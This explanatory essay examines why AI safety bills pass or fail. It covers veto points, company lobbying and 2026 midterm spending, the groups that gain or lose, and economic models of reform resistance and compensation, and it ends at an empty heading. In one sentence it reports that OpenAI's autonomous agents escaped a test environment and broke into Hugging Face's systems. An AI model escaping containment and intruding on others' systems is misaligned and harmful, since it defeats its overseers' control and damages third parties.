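# Passing AI safety regulation: comprehensive bills, piecemeal laws and the conflict over who pays

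## Who gains and who loses from AI safety regulation

AI safety regulation is law that requires the people who build or use artificial intelligence to guard against the harm it can do. It typically requires them to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, publish a plan for managing its risks, protect it from theft and tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Legislators in the United States, the European Union, South Korea and Canada have all attempted such laws in the 2020s. Some attempts failed, and others were cut back heavily before they passed. One explanation is distributive conflict, which is disagreement over who bears the costs of a policy and who gets the gains. People can disagree about this even when they agree that a law would do more good than harm overall.

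Legislators can regulate AI through one comprehensive bill or several narrow ones. A comprehensive bill, also called an omnibus, covers many risks, duties and groups and goes to a vote as a whole. For example, it might set rules for the largest models, for employers' hiring software and for chatbots that talk to children. Piecemeal legislation covers the same ground with separate bills, each on one risk or duty, which pass or fail separately. Both kinds are common in the United States. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) analysed 150 AI-related bills from the 2023–2024 Congress, and the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, counted over 1,500 in state legislatures in a single year.

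### How a bill passes and where it stops

In Congress, and in every state except Nebraska, a bill must pass two chambers. A member introduces it, and the chamber's leaders send it to a committee, which holds hearings, amends the text and votes on whether to advance it. Bills that cost money often go to a budget committee as well. The full chamber then debates and votes. The second chamber repeats the process, and if it changes the text, the two must agree on one version. The governor, or the president for a federal bill, then signs or vetoes it.

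Each of these stages is a veto point, a place where somebody can stop the bill. A committee chair can decline to schedule a hearing, and the bill dies without a vote. Floor leaders can leave it off the calendar until the session ends. A veto is usually final, since an override takes two-thirds of both chambers in Congress and a supermajority in most states. The US Senate adds an obstacle of its own, because ending debate on most bills takes 60 of its 100 votes. As NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points out, this makes it much easier for a determined opponent to stop or dilute a law than for its supporters to pass one. A comprehensive bill brings all its opponents to the same veto points at once. A narrow bill meets fewer of them, though it also brings fewer friends. (Formal models of voting show how even a bill that most people would gain from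 can fail this way.)

### The companies

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models. Laws usually define them by revenue and by the computing power they use, often 10^26 operations. They bear most of the direct burden of a safety law, including staff, testing, later releases and legal liability when something goes wrong. In return they get some protection against a reckless competitor and, if the law is national, one set of rules in place of many. Because they are few and each has a great deal at stake, they are a concentrated interest, the kind of group for which organising is worthwhile.

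Smaller developers may face the same duties with far less money to meet them. Open-weight developers, who publish a model's trained parameters for anyone to download and run, worry in particular about laws that hold them responsible for what strangers do with their models. They cannot monitor or recall a model once it is out, so such a law could force them to stop publishing models this way. R Street argues that small firms are also politically weak, because large companies have already paid the fixed cost of setting up in Washington and entrepreneurs who have yet to enter the market have nobody to speak for them.

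A leading developer can be on either side of a safety bill, because a bill that raises its costs may hurt smaller rivals more. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 20% for one that takes in $50 million, so the larger company might welcome the bill for the damage it does to the smaller one. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. R Street connects it to Bruce Yandle's older "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory, in which sincere campaigners for a restriction (the Baptists who wanted alcohol sales banned) and businesses that profit from it (the bootleggers) support the same law for different reasons. On this view, safety advocates make the moral case for regulation and incumbent developers gain market share from it. R Street adds that companies also help write rules to defend themselves, because they expect worse ones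 if they stay away.

Whether the theory holds depends heavily on the details of the bill. If a law applies only above a revenue threshold, the small company in the example pays nothing, and the law can burden only large rivals. The leading developers also do not act as a bloc, as their political spending shows. A company that fears a catastrophe would back many of the same bills as one that wants to hurt its competitors, so support alone does not reveal the motive. A better test is whether the company accepts duties that fall mainly on itself.

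Firms that only use AI, such as banks, hospitals, landlords and employers of every kind, lose little from a law about catastrophic risks in frontier models. The products they buy might become slightly more expensive or arrive later, but the firms gain some assurance about those products. A law about automated decisions in hiring or lending burdens them more, because they must do the paperwork and face the lawsuits. They have chambers of commerce and trade associations in every legislative district, so a comprehensive bill that covers them faces many experienced opponents.

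### What the companies spend

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia each spent a record sum on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from POGO, an organisation that monitors the US government, puts their combined spending at about $7.5 million for the quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, and about $37 million since the start of 2024. The companies' own filings total only $5.79 million ($2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to accounting methods, since Nvidia reports under a tax-code definition of lobbying and the other two under the lobbying statute. Spending has clearly grown, with Nvidia's rising from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025. Older technology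 companies still spend more than the AI developers. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

Much of this lobbying concerns who pays. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, Anthropic lobbied on a bill that would make data centre developers cover the centres' electricity costs, while OpenAI lobbied on copyright law and safety oversight of frontier models.

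Election money is larger and more evenly divided. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the November 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; the investors Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic and its chief executive Dario Amodei |
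| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own figures |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Primary of Alex Bores, architect of New York's AI law | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The table uses NDTV Profit's figures, with one qualification about the backers. Anthropic gave its own millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not spend them on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Technology money paid for both sides, and the side asking for stricter rules spent more. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

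The effect of the money is harder to judge. Leading the Future's success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Bores lost, but the side that supported him had spent nearly twice as much as the side that opposed him. A few days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and the campaign-finance observers he interviewed attributed the retreat to public hostility. Brockman also withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested over the Bores race. Even if the money cannot elect a majority, it may buy enough access to hold up a bill at one veto point.

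### The states, the public, parents and creators

State governments could lose authority. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, a key dispute between the rival committees is whether Congress should create one national system that overrides (preempts) state laws or leave states free to keep their own safeguards. Federal law can set a floor, which lets stricter state laws stand, or a ceiling, which removes them. A federal safety law can therefore remove more protection from a state than it adds. States can resist without a campaign fund because their officials hold office, enforce laws and have influence with their delegations in Congress. Support for state rules also crosses party lines. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's Republican governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's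 funders oppose. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, won seats in the House.

Nearly everyone is exposed to AI accidents or misuse, and a safety law somewhat reduces each person's chance of a very large loss. These people are hard to organise because nobody can name those whom a law will save from an attack that never happens, and few voters will give up their time for a slight change in the odds. Advocacy groups and a few rich donors act on their behalf. Victims of actual incidents have a more direct stake. One is Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, whose systems OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into in July 2026 after escaping a test environment.

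Parents are as numerous and scattered as the general public, but the harms they fear have identifiable victims. Age checks and limits on chatbots would help parents directly, at some cost to the companies that run the services. A law about catastrophic risks from frontier AI would not change a thirteen-year-old's daily conversations with a chatbot. Anthropic lobbied on the artificial-intelligence provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act, among other subjects.

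Creators (writers, musicians, artists and actors) mostly want developers to get their consent and pay them when training a model on their work or imitating it. Testing whether a model can help build weapons does not meet these demands. Creators are well organised for their numbers because they have guilds, publishers and record companies, and they can offer or withhold support for a broad bill depending on whether it contains a copyright clause.

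### Safety rules and job protection

Safety rules and job protections address different risks from AI. Safety rules aim to prevent catastrophic accidents and misuse, while job protections deal with the effects of a model that works as intended. A customer-service system could pass every safety test and still replace a whole department. Severance pay, retraining and notice of layoffs would not change the chance of a catastrophe. The two aims can even conflict, because a model that is more reliable and easier to control is also a better substitute for an employee. Some measures serve both, such as a requirement that a human make certain decisions or a general slowdown in AI.

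A worker who fears displacement therefore gains from a safety bill as a member of the public but not as a worker. That worker may be indifferent to the bill, or a union may make its support conditional on labour provisions. Legislators have so far rarely proposed the most direct remedy, which is compensation such as income support or shorter hours. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) searched 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 for proposed responses to AI's effect on work. Investment in and promotion of AI made up 55.2% of the mentions, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation 2.3%. These figures count mentions in speeches and don't cover worker protection laws, but they suggest that legislators are giving compensation little consideration.

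Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, find no economy-wide job loss in records from the payroll company ADP, but they do find a gap among young workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, this gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

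The same economists do not claim that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Their full paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), adds that the ADP sample contains too many large firms. But the declines are mainly in occupations where AI replaces tasks rather than assisting with them, which interest rates or remote work would not obviously explain. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses official survey data on graduates aged 22 to 25 and finds no spike in unemployment in summer 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but had stopped searching. Both results could be true, because graduates whom software firms no longer hire may be finding work elsewhere. That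 would lower employment in exposed occupations without raising unemployment overall.

The gap in the payroll data comes mainly from reduced hiring, with little increase in departures. This matters a good deal for politics because laid-off workers know what has happened and may have a union, whereas graduates who never got an interview have no employer to bargain with and often cannot tell whether AI was the reason. If AI is the cause, the people who have lost most so far are among the hardest to organise, while the experienced workers who are represented in bargaining have not fallen behind.

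### What the public wants

Large majorities of Americans say in polls that they want more rules for AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, while 12% wanted less. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

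Those answers do not show what people would give up, or which protection they would choose if a bill offered only one. The separate questions in an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, are more useful here. Of those asked, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65% a high risk that it will eliminate many jobs, and 33% a high risk of human extinction. Quinnipiac found 73% "concerned" about a threat to human survival, but people can be concerned about something they think unlikely. About twice as many people saw a high risk of job loss as of extinction, and of those two risks a frontier safety bill addresses only extinction. Navigator's respondents also ranked AI below inflation and the economy, so a legislator who disappoints them on AI may not lose many votes.

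The argument so far assumes that comprehensive safety regulation would benefit most people, which some dispute. R Street holds that AI will probably be broadly good for human welfare, that regulation protects incumbents at consumers' expense, and that insurers and voluntary standards bodies could manage the risks better. The polls measure what people want, not whether regulation would benefit them, and half of the respondents in the ABC poll said AI was good for them personally. The largest supposed benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, rests on probabilities that nobody has measured, and the harm from delaying useful products is almost as hard to estimate. A particular bill may well be worth passing, but groups that block one that isn't benefit the public whatever their reasons, and some defenders of a slow legislature think this happens often.

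## Why a bill that would benefit most people can lose

A bill can leave most people better off and still fail, even if everyone involved judges their own interests correctly. Economists studying why governments keep harmful tariffs and runaway deficits found several ways this can happen. Some people who would gain may not know it. The opponents may be fewer but better organised. Or two groups may both want a reform while each waits for the other to pay for it. In each case the economists assumed that the reform was worth having, so their explanations cannot show that a particular AI bill was.

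### Voters who cannot tell whether they will lose

Take 100 voters and a bill that would add 5 to the incomes of 51 of them and take 1 from each of the other 49. The winners gain 255 in total and the losers give up 49, so the net gain is 206. If all the voters knew how they would fare, the bill would pass by 51 votes to 49. Now suppose that only 49 of the winners know they will win. The remaining 51 voters know that two of them will gain and 49 will lose, but not which. Each of them can expect

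(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51 = −39 / 51 ≈ −0.76

and so votes against, and the bill fails by 51 to 49. Had it somehow passed, two of its opponents would have joined the 49 known winners to keep it.

*Understanding Economic Policy Reform* (Rodrik 1996) gives this example, with the amounts in Polish zlotys, to explain a result from *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik 1991). The earlier paper uses different numbers. In its version, 40% of people know they will gain 0.2 each. The other 60% know that a third of them will also gain 0.2 and two thirds will lose 0.2, but not which of them, so each expects to lose about 0.067. They reject a reform that 60% of the population would have welcomed afterwards.

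In both examples the voters are rational, look ahead, know the overall numbers and do not mind risk. The result depends on the vote taking no account of how much each person stands to gain or lose. In Rodrik's example the 49 known winners gain 245 in total and the other 51 lose 39, so the winners could pay the others to agree and still be much better off, but they cannot do this through a ballot. A promise to pay them later is hard to believe, because the winners could break it once the bill had passed. Fernandez and Rodrik add that the result also holds if the decision follows the wishes of the median interest group instead of a popular vote, which is closer to how a legislature works.

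Workers who don't know whether AI will replace them are in a similar position, except that a lost job is a large loss for a few people. Suppose a comprehensive bill gives employers clear national rules for using AI, and they adopt it faster as a result. Of 100 voters, 90 would gain 4 each from cheaper and safer services, and 10 would lose their jobs at a cost of 30 each, for a net gain of 60. Suppose also that 45 voters know their jobs are secure, while the other 55 know only that ten of them will lose their jobs. Each of the 55 expects to lose about 2.2 on average ((45 × 4 − 10 × 30) / 55 ≈ −2.2), so the bill fails by 55 to 45 although 90 voters would have gained. With these invented numbers, a bill with a net gain fails whenever a lost job costs between 18 and 36. Below 18, the 55 would support the bill, and above 36, its total losses would exceed its total gains.

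This argument applies only if the bill itself changes workers' chance of losing their jobs. A law that only covers the testing of frontier models barely affects that chance, so uncertainty about displacement is no reason to oppose it. The argument does apply to bills that also settle how freely employers may use AI. The same uncertainty could even give workers a reason to support a bill that slowed their replacement.

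Uncertainty can also lead voters to accept a reform that most of them will regret. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, 30% of people will gain 0.3 each and 70% will lose 0.067, but only 10% know in advance that they will gain. Each of the other 90% expects to gain 0.015 on average and votes for the reform. Once it is in force, the 70% discover that they have lost and can vote to repeal it. If voters reject a reform, however, they learn nothing new about who would have gained. Mistaken rejections therefore tend to last longer than mistaken approvals, which creates a bias towards the status quo. Voters who foresee a repeal may also oppose a reform because they would not have time to recover what they spent on adjusting to it.

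Fernandez and Rodrik point to trade liberalisation in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments imposed it against the wishes of business, which then became its strongest defender. Unlike tariffs, AI keeps changing whether or not a bill passes, so a worker who cannot tell today whether AI threatens her job may well know in two years. A rejected AI bill could therefore win more support later without any change to its text.

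Ciccone (2004), in a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform*, showed that the bias against reform is not a general result. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model of trade, uncertainty can lead voters to pass and keep a reform that they would have rejected if fully informed. The reform can pass because most people stand to lose a little and a few to gain a lot, and everyone who is unsure has a chance of being among the few. Workers also risk less because they can stay in their present industry if the favoured one turns out not to suit them. The reform can then survive because some people move into the work it favours and vote to keep it. An accountant who retrained as an AI auditor because a law created demand for auditors would probably defend that law, even if she would have opposed it had she known in advance what retraining would cost her.

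Uncertainty can also protect voters from bad bills. If Rodrik's numbers were reversed, so that 51 people gained 1 and 49 lost 5, the bill would reduce total income by 194, but a fully informed electorate would pass it by 51 to 49. If nobody knew who would win, each voter would expect to lose 1.94 and all would reject it. Ciccone's 2001 working paper makes the general point that uncertainty shared equally by everyone blocks only policies that reduce total income. In Rodrik's original example, the bill would have passed if nobody had known who would win, since each of the 100 voters would have expected to gain 2.06. It loses because 49 of the winners already know who they are, which leaves only two winning places for the other 51 voters.

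Ciccone also built a version of the trade model in which the bias against reform returns. In that version, moving between industries costs nothing, but workers learn how productive they are in the other industry only by working there. The direction of the bias therefore depends on details, and for an AI bill the most important are probably who already knows they would gain and how easily people could change their work to suit the law.

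All of this assumes that voters are rational. Econlib, an economics website, criticises Rodrik for refusing on principle to consider that they might be irrational. A worker who greatly overestimates the chance of being replaced would vote against a bill for a reason that the model excludes, and the vote count would look the same as if the model were right.

### Opponents who find it easier to organise

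Most people never vote on a bill. Those who want to influence one have to lobby, testify or pay for a campaign, which is much easier for some groups than others. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety bill would cost five AI developers $2 billion and bring 300 million people benefits worth $10 billion. The net gain would be $8 billion, but on average each company would lose $400 million, while each person would gain about $33.

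Suppose that a $100 million lobbying campaign would make the bill ten percentage points less likely to pass. The campaign would save the five companies $200 million on average, which is $40 million each for a contribution of $20 million. They can agree on this in one meeting, and each can see whether the other four have paid. The campaign would cost the public $1 billion on average, so preventing it would be worth up to $3.30 to each person. But one person's $3.30 has practically no effect on the outcome, and that person gets the $33 anyway if the bill passes, so each person does better by leaving the work to others.

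Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, turned this into a general theory. He argued that members of a large group will not act on a common interest unless somebody compels them or they personally gain something by joining, though many people had assumed that they would. A union, for example, can offer legal help or insurance to members only, which gives people a private reason to pay dues that also fund its campaigns. Small groups need fewer such inducements, and Olson described the typical result as the "exploitation of the great by the small" in his dictionary entry *collective action* (2008).

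Small groups can also have this difficulty. None of the five companies would pay for the $100 million campaign alone, because it would save each company only $40 million. If one company bore 60% of the bill's cost, the campaign would save that company $120 million, so it would pay for the campaign alone. Opposition is therefore most likely when a bill's costs fall mainly on one or two companies.

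The economist George Stigler extended this reasoning from blocking rules to writing them. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* credits his 1971 article with undermining the idea that regulation arises only to correct market failures in the public interest. Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which shapes it mainly for its own benefit. He allowed for exceptions, writing that an industry may seek regulation or have it "thrust upon it" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018). The five companies in the example can therefore win either by stopping the bill or by having it rewritten so that most of the cost falls on firms that have not yet entered the market.

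A theory that can explain both why a bill fails and why it passes is hard to test unless somebody checks who asked for each clause. A ProMarket article on the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's paper lists five weaknesses in the paper. The first is that Stigler overclaimed, and the main example is the "as a rule" sentence. Olson's theory is also more useful for predicting how hard a group will try than whether it will succeed, since the same amount of lobbying doesn't always win the same number of votes.

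Political spending on AI in 2026 only partly fits the theory. A small group with large stakes should be willing to spend, and the AI companies were, but they funded both sides. The review essay *Olson's Logic of Collective Action* discusses a mechanism that might help explain this, in which a firm sells an ordinary product and uses the profits to provide a public good. A developer that sincerely wanted regulation and paid for a campaign out of its sales would be an example.

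### Waiting for the other side to pay

A reform can fail to pass even when hardly anyone defends the present situation. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1991) asked why governments let deficits and inflation grow for years when everyone could see that taxes would have to rise. They borrowed the "war of attrition" from biology, where two animals fight over a prize and the fight harms both until one gives up. In their version, two groups agree that taxes must rise, but the group that gives in first pays the larger share, so each waits for the other to give in.

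Suppose the reform costs 10 in total. The side that concedes pays 7 and the other pays 3, while each month of delay costs each side 1. A side that holds out for another month pays 1, but saves 4 if the other side concedes in that month. It therefore holds out as long as it thinks the chance of a concession that month is greater than one in four.

Alesina and Drazen's model balances the same cost and benefit at every moment, but adds that each group knows how much the delay hurts it and not how much it hurts the other. At first, each can hope that the other is suffering badly and will soon give in. The longer the other group holds out, the clearer it becomes that it can bear the delay, and the less reason there is to expect a concession. Eventually, the group that the delay hurts more gives in. If both groups knew from the start which one this would be, that group would concede immediately.

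When the cost is split more unequally, each side gains more by outlasting the other, so even a small chance of a concession becomes worth waiting for. In the table below, the reform costs 10 and each month of delay costs each side 1, as before.

| Conceding side pays / other side pays | Saving from outlasting the other side | Chance of a concession needed each month to justify waiting | Average length of the standoff |
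|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 | 0 | Waiting is never worthwhile | None |
| 6 / 4 | 2 | More than 1 in 2 | 1.3 months |
| 7 / 3 | 4 | More than 1 in 4 | 2.3 months |
| 9 / 1 | 8 | More than 1 in 8 | 4.3 months |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes each side concedes each month with exactly the probability in the column before it. In the 7 / 3 case, the chance that neither concedes is 3/4 × 3/4, or 9/16, so the standoff has a 7/16 chance of ending each month and lasts about 2.3 months on average. Alesina and Drazen prove the general result that reform happens at once when the shares are equal, and comes later the more the loser has to pay. They treat the inequality of the shares as a measure of how polarised a society is.

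The main historical example is France after the First World War. In autumn 1922 a centrist finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20% across the board. Conservatives preferred indirect taxes, which fell mostly on the poor, and Socialists wanted a levy on capital, so both opposed him. Eighteen months of inaction followed, while inflation rose and capital left the country. The legislature passed a conservative tax bill in March 1924, but it brought only temporary relief. Prime Minister Raymond Poincaré's successful 1926 programme closely resembled his 1924 one. The 1926 programme raised indirect taxes and the income tax on the lower middle class, and it cut rates for the richest. Britain also had a large deficit, but its Conservatives were dominant and closed it quickly, in ways that suited their supporters.

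Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, used the model to guide a study of a large sample of countries. They found that governments were more likely to stabilise their finances during a crisis, when they were newly in office, and when they had a large majority and faced few constraints. This is what one would expect if reform has to wait until one side can impose its terms. The finding about crises is weaker evidence than it looks, because reform only becomes an issue when existing policy is failing. Rodrik adds that people can dismiss any crisis without a reform as not yet severe enough.

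Alesina and Drazen take the division of the burden as given, which Rodrik calls unsatisfactory because the people who design a reform can change that division. Their model also requires delay to hurt both sides. High inflation hurts almost everyone, but an AI developer that prefers to have no safety law loses nothing while Congress argues about one. In the model, a group that suffers little enough from waiting never concedes, so the bill would never pass. The model better fits the dispute over preemption, where both sides have a reason to settle because developers have to deal with a different law in each state and safety advocates have to do without a national standard. A serious accident would make waiting more harmful, at least for the public and its representatives, and in the model greater harm from waiting brings agreement sooner.

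### What to look for in a legislative record

If uncertainty is stopping a bill, its opponents will include people who would gain from it. Many witnesses at the hearings will say they cannot tell how the bill would affect them, and few will be able to name their losses. Amendments that spell out who is covered should win votes even when they leave the total cost unchanged. The bill should also do better after new information arrives, perhaps from a neighbouring state that has tried something similar. Once the law is in force, support should grow and attempts to repeal it should fail. Growing support would not prove that the earlier rejection was a mistake, however, because, as Ciccone points out, people change their work to suit a law and then defend it.

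A bill is more likely to fail quietly when its opponents are better organised than its supporters. In such cases, polls show broad support, and the only active opponents are a few firms or associations that spend heavily on lobbying. The bill dies in committee without a recorded vote, or passes with exemptions that match what those opponents asked for. An exemption is stronger evidence of their influence if it removes a protection the public would have had. An amendment that lowers a company's costs but leaves the protection intact may be better drafting. New information should make little difference to the result, since the opponents already know what they would lose.

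In a war of attrition, both sides say that a law is needed but argue about who should pay. In the historical cases Alesina and Drazen studied, several attempts usually failed before one succeeded, often on terms much like those rejected earlier. The successful attempt usually came when one side had become politically dominant, and the weaker groups paid more. An AI bill that passed soon after an election, in much the same form that the losing side had refused before, would fit this pattern. A bill that passed because its sponsors had reduced its opponents' share of the cost would not.

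These signs overlap. A bill that fails several times and then passes could have been held up by uncertainty or by a war of attrition, so it is important to find out what changed before it passed. New information about who would lose suggests uncertainty, while a shift in power or greater harm from waiting suggests attrition. A bill that deserved to fail might have much the same record, since companies also lobby against bad bills and witnesses have good reason to doubt them. Ruling this out would require an estimate of the bill's benefits from someone other than its supporters or opponents.

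## How compensation, sequencing and packaging change the vote

Legislators who expect a bill to fail can sometimes save it without giving up its purpose. They can compensate the people it would hurt, pass the parts of a reform one after another, or combine provisions that would fail separately. Each approach works only under certain conditions and can produce a law that leaves people worse off than no law.

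### Compensation and the promise to pay

In the 100-voter example, the 51 uncertain voters reject the bill because only two of them will gain 5 and the other 49 will lose 1. Suppose the 49 known winners promise to pay 1 to everyone who turns out to lose, which would cost each of them 1 out of their 5. If p is the chance that they keep the promise, each uncertain voter can expect

(2 × 5 − 49 × 1 + 49 × p) / 51

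This is above zero only if p is greater than 39/49, or about 0.80. An offer that covers every loss in full will therefore fail if voters see a one-in-four chance that the winners will break it. Promising 2 per loser would lower the required p to about 0.40, but the winners would then save twice as much by breaking the promise.

They could break it easily, because once the bill has passed, the 49 who are paying need only two more votes to cancel the payments. The two voters who won unexpectedly receive none of the money, so they have no reason to defend it. Fernandez and Rodrik call such a scheme time-inconsistent, meaning that people have good reason to agree to it beforehand and to abandon it afterwards. Voters who expect this will put p well below 0.80. This commitment problem explains why a bill can fail even when its winners could afford to pay its losers several times over.

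Jain and Mukand (2003), in *Redistributive Promises and the Adoption of Economic Reform*, studied what happens when voters decide on compensation after the reform passes. According to a summary on an economics blog, *Political Economy of Reform* (2008), a reform that raises total income can then pass despite the uncertainty, but a reform that would benefit a majority still cannot. The reason is who will control the later vote. Suppose that 40 voters know they will gain 5. Of the other 60, five will gain 5 and 55 will lose 1, but none of them knows which group they will be in. Without compensation, each of the 60 expects to lose 0.5, and the bill fails. But if it passed, the 55 losers would be the majority. They could tax the 45 winners 2 each and share the 90, leaving each loser about 0.64 ahead. The 60 can work this out in advance, so each expects to gain about 0.83 and votes for the bill.

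A promise of compensation is therefore most believable when the people owed the money will have enough votes to claim it. Displaced workers would probably be a minority, which makes a promise to them less believable. If ten people in a hundred lose their jobs because of a bill, the other ninety will decide whether to keep paying them.

In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Daron Acemoglu gives a more general explanation. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient arrangement whoever starts with the legal rights, because those who gain most can pay the rest to agree. Courts enforce such deals in business, but in politics the people in power would have to enforce the deal against themselves, with no higher authority to make them. A group with power may then keep a wasteful policy because, if it gave the policy up, it could no longer insist on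 being paid. A laboratory experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem* supports this account. Participants reached better outcomes for the group when they had more ways to commit themselves to a deal, even if using them meant handing some political power to others.

Drafters can make a promise of compensation harder to break by having the reform lapse whenever the payments stop. Each known winner then has to choose between paying 1 and losing 5, and will go on paying. A later majority could repeal that clause, but only by getting another bill past every veto point. The obstacles that stop reforms therefore also protect compensation once it is law. Money that a legislature must approve every year lacks this protection, because its recipients need a majority each time.

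Paying in advance avoids the question of trust. The known winners could get the consent of all 51 uncertain voters by giving them about 0.77 each when the bill passes, at a total cost of 39. Nobody would need to work out who the losers were, though the 49 who went on to lose 1 would still be about 0.23 worse off than if the bill had failed. But the sponsors need only two more votes, which they could get with two payments of 0.77, or about 1.5 in total. The other 49 uncertain voters would then face the same risk and receive nothing. Compensation meant to win a vote goes to the people who can change the result, and they may not be the ones who lose most.

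Arel-Bundock and Pelc (2021), in *Mass Attitudes Towards Public Buyouts of Vested Interest Groups*, study a more generous form of compensation, the buyout, in which the government compensates a blocking group in full and borrows the money against the savings from the reform. In survey experiments on tax simplification, coal phase-outs and amnesty programmes, they found that people who favoured buyouts in one area tended to favour them in the others. A buyout needs savings that can repay the loan. A law that helped employers adopt AI might provide them through extra tax revenue. A law that makes a catastrophe less likely may be worth far more, but it brings in no money to borrow against.

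Even if everyone believes a promise of compensation, the money has to reach the right people. In the earlier example of a bill that speeds up the use of AI, the 90 winners gain 360 in total and ten people lose jobs worth 30 each, so the gains could compensate up to twelve people. If three people who would have lost their jobs anyway also qualified, the payments would come to 390, more than the winners' total gain. A stricter test would exclude those three, but it would also exclude people who cannot prove that AI caused their loss, such as graduates whom nobody hired.

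Collecting the money can be just as difficult, because many governments have a limited ability to identify and tax winners. In *State Capacity, Redistributive Compensation and the Political Economy of Economic Policy Reform*, Jain and Majumdar (2020) find that if the reform itself determines who wins and who loses, a more capable state always makes it easier to adopt reforms that could leave everyone better off. When a reform comes in stages, a more capable state can make adopting such reforms harder.

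### Sequencing: learning from a first step

The voters in the 100-voter example know the bill's total effect and are unsure only about how it will affect them. With AI, nobody knows the total effect either. Dewatripont and Roland's *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (1995) models reforms with both kinds of uncertainty. Using Eastern Europe's move from planned to market economies as its case, it compares a "big bang", in which the government does everything at once, with a gradual programme. It finds that a gradual programme may be easier to start.

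Suppose, for illustration, that most voters think a two-part AI law is equally likely to bring each of them a gain of 10 or a loss of 14, for an average expected loss of 2. They could repeal the law if it went badly, but companies would already have rebuilt their systems around it, so each voter would still end up 12 worse off. The option to repeal therefore reduces the expected loss only to 1, and they still reject the law. Now suppose that the legislature passes part one alone, that its results reveal whether the whole law would work, and that undoing it would leave each voter only 4 worse off. If the results are good, the legislature adds part two, and each voter gains 9, allowing 1 for the delay. If they are bad, it repeals part one. Each voter now expects to gain 2.5 on average ((9 − 4) / 2), so part one passes.

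The first step has to be informative about the rest, and the loss from undoing it has to be small (below 9 with these numbers). If part one revealed nothing about part two, the voters would still face the same gamble after it, and the delay would have left them worse off. Legislators might learn a good deal from a year of published test results about whether mandatory testing is practical, but they would learn little about whether developers should be liable for accidents.

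A reform step that supporters can easily undo is also easy for opponents to undo, so a gradual reform needs people who will defend it. An earlier paper on the same transition, *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, compares two ways of making a reform last. Big-bang reformers rely on speed to constrain the next government. Gradualists order the steps so that each creates a constituency for the next, and Dewatripont and Roland recommend choosing the order with this in mind. In a 1993 version of the paper, they add that companies may invest more under a gradual programme when a big bang would have led them to wait and see, and that this investment makes the reform harder to reverse.

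On this reasoning, the first part to pass should be one whose beneficiaries will want the second. A duty to report AI incidents might be a good first step, since insurers and safety researchers would come to rely on the data and would probably support audits that improved it. A subsidy for small developers would be more popular with its recipients but would give them no reason to support audits.

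### When a first step blocks the rest

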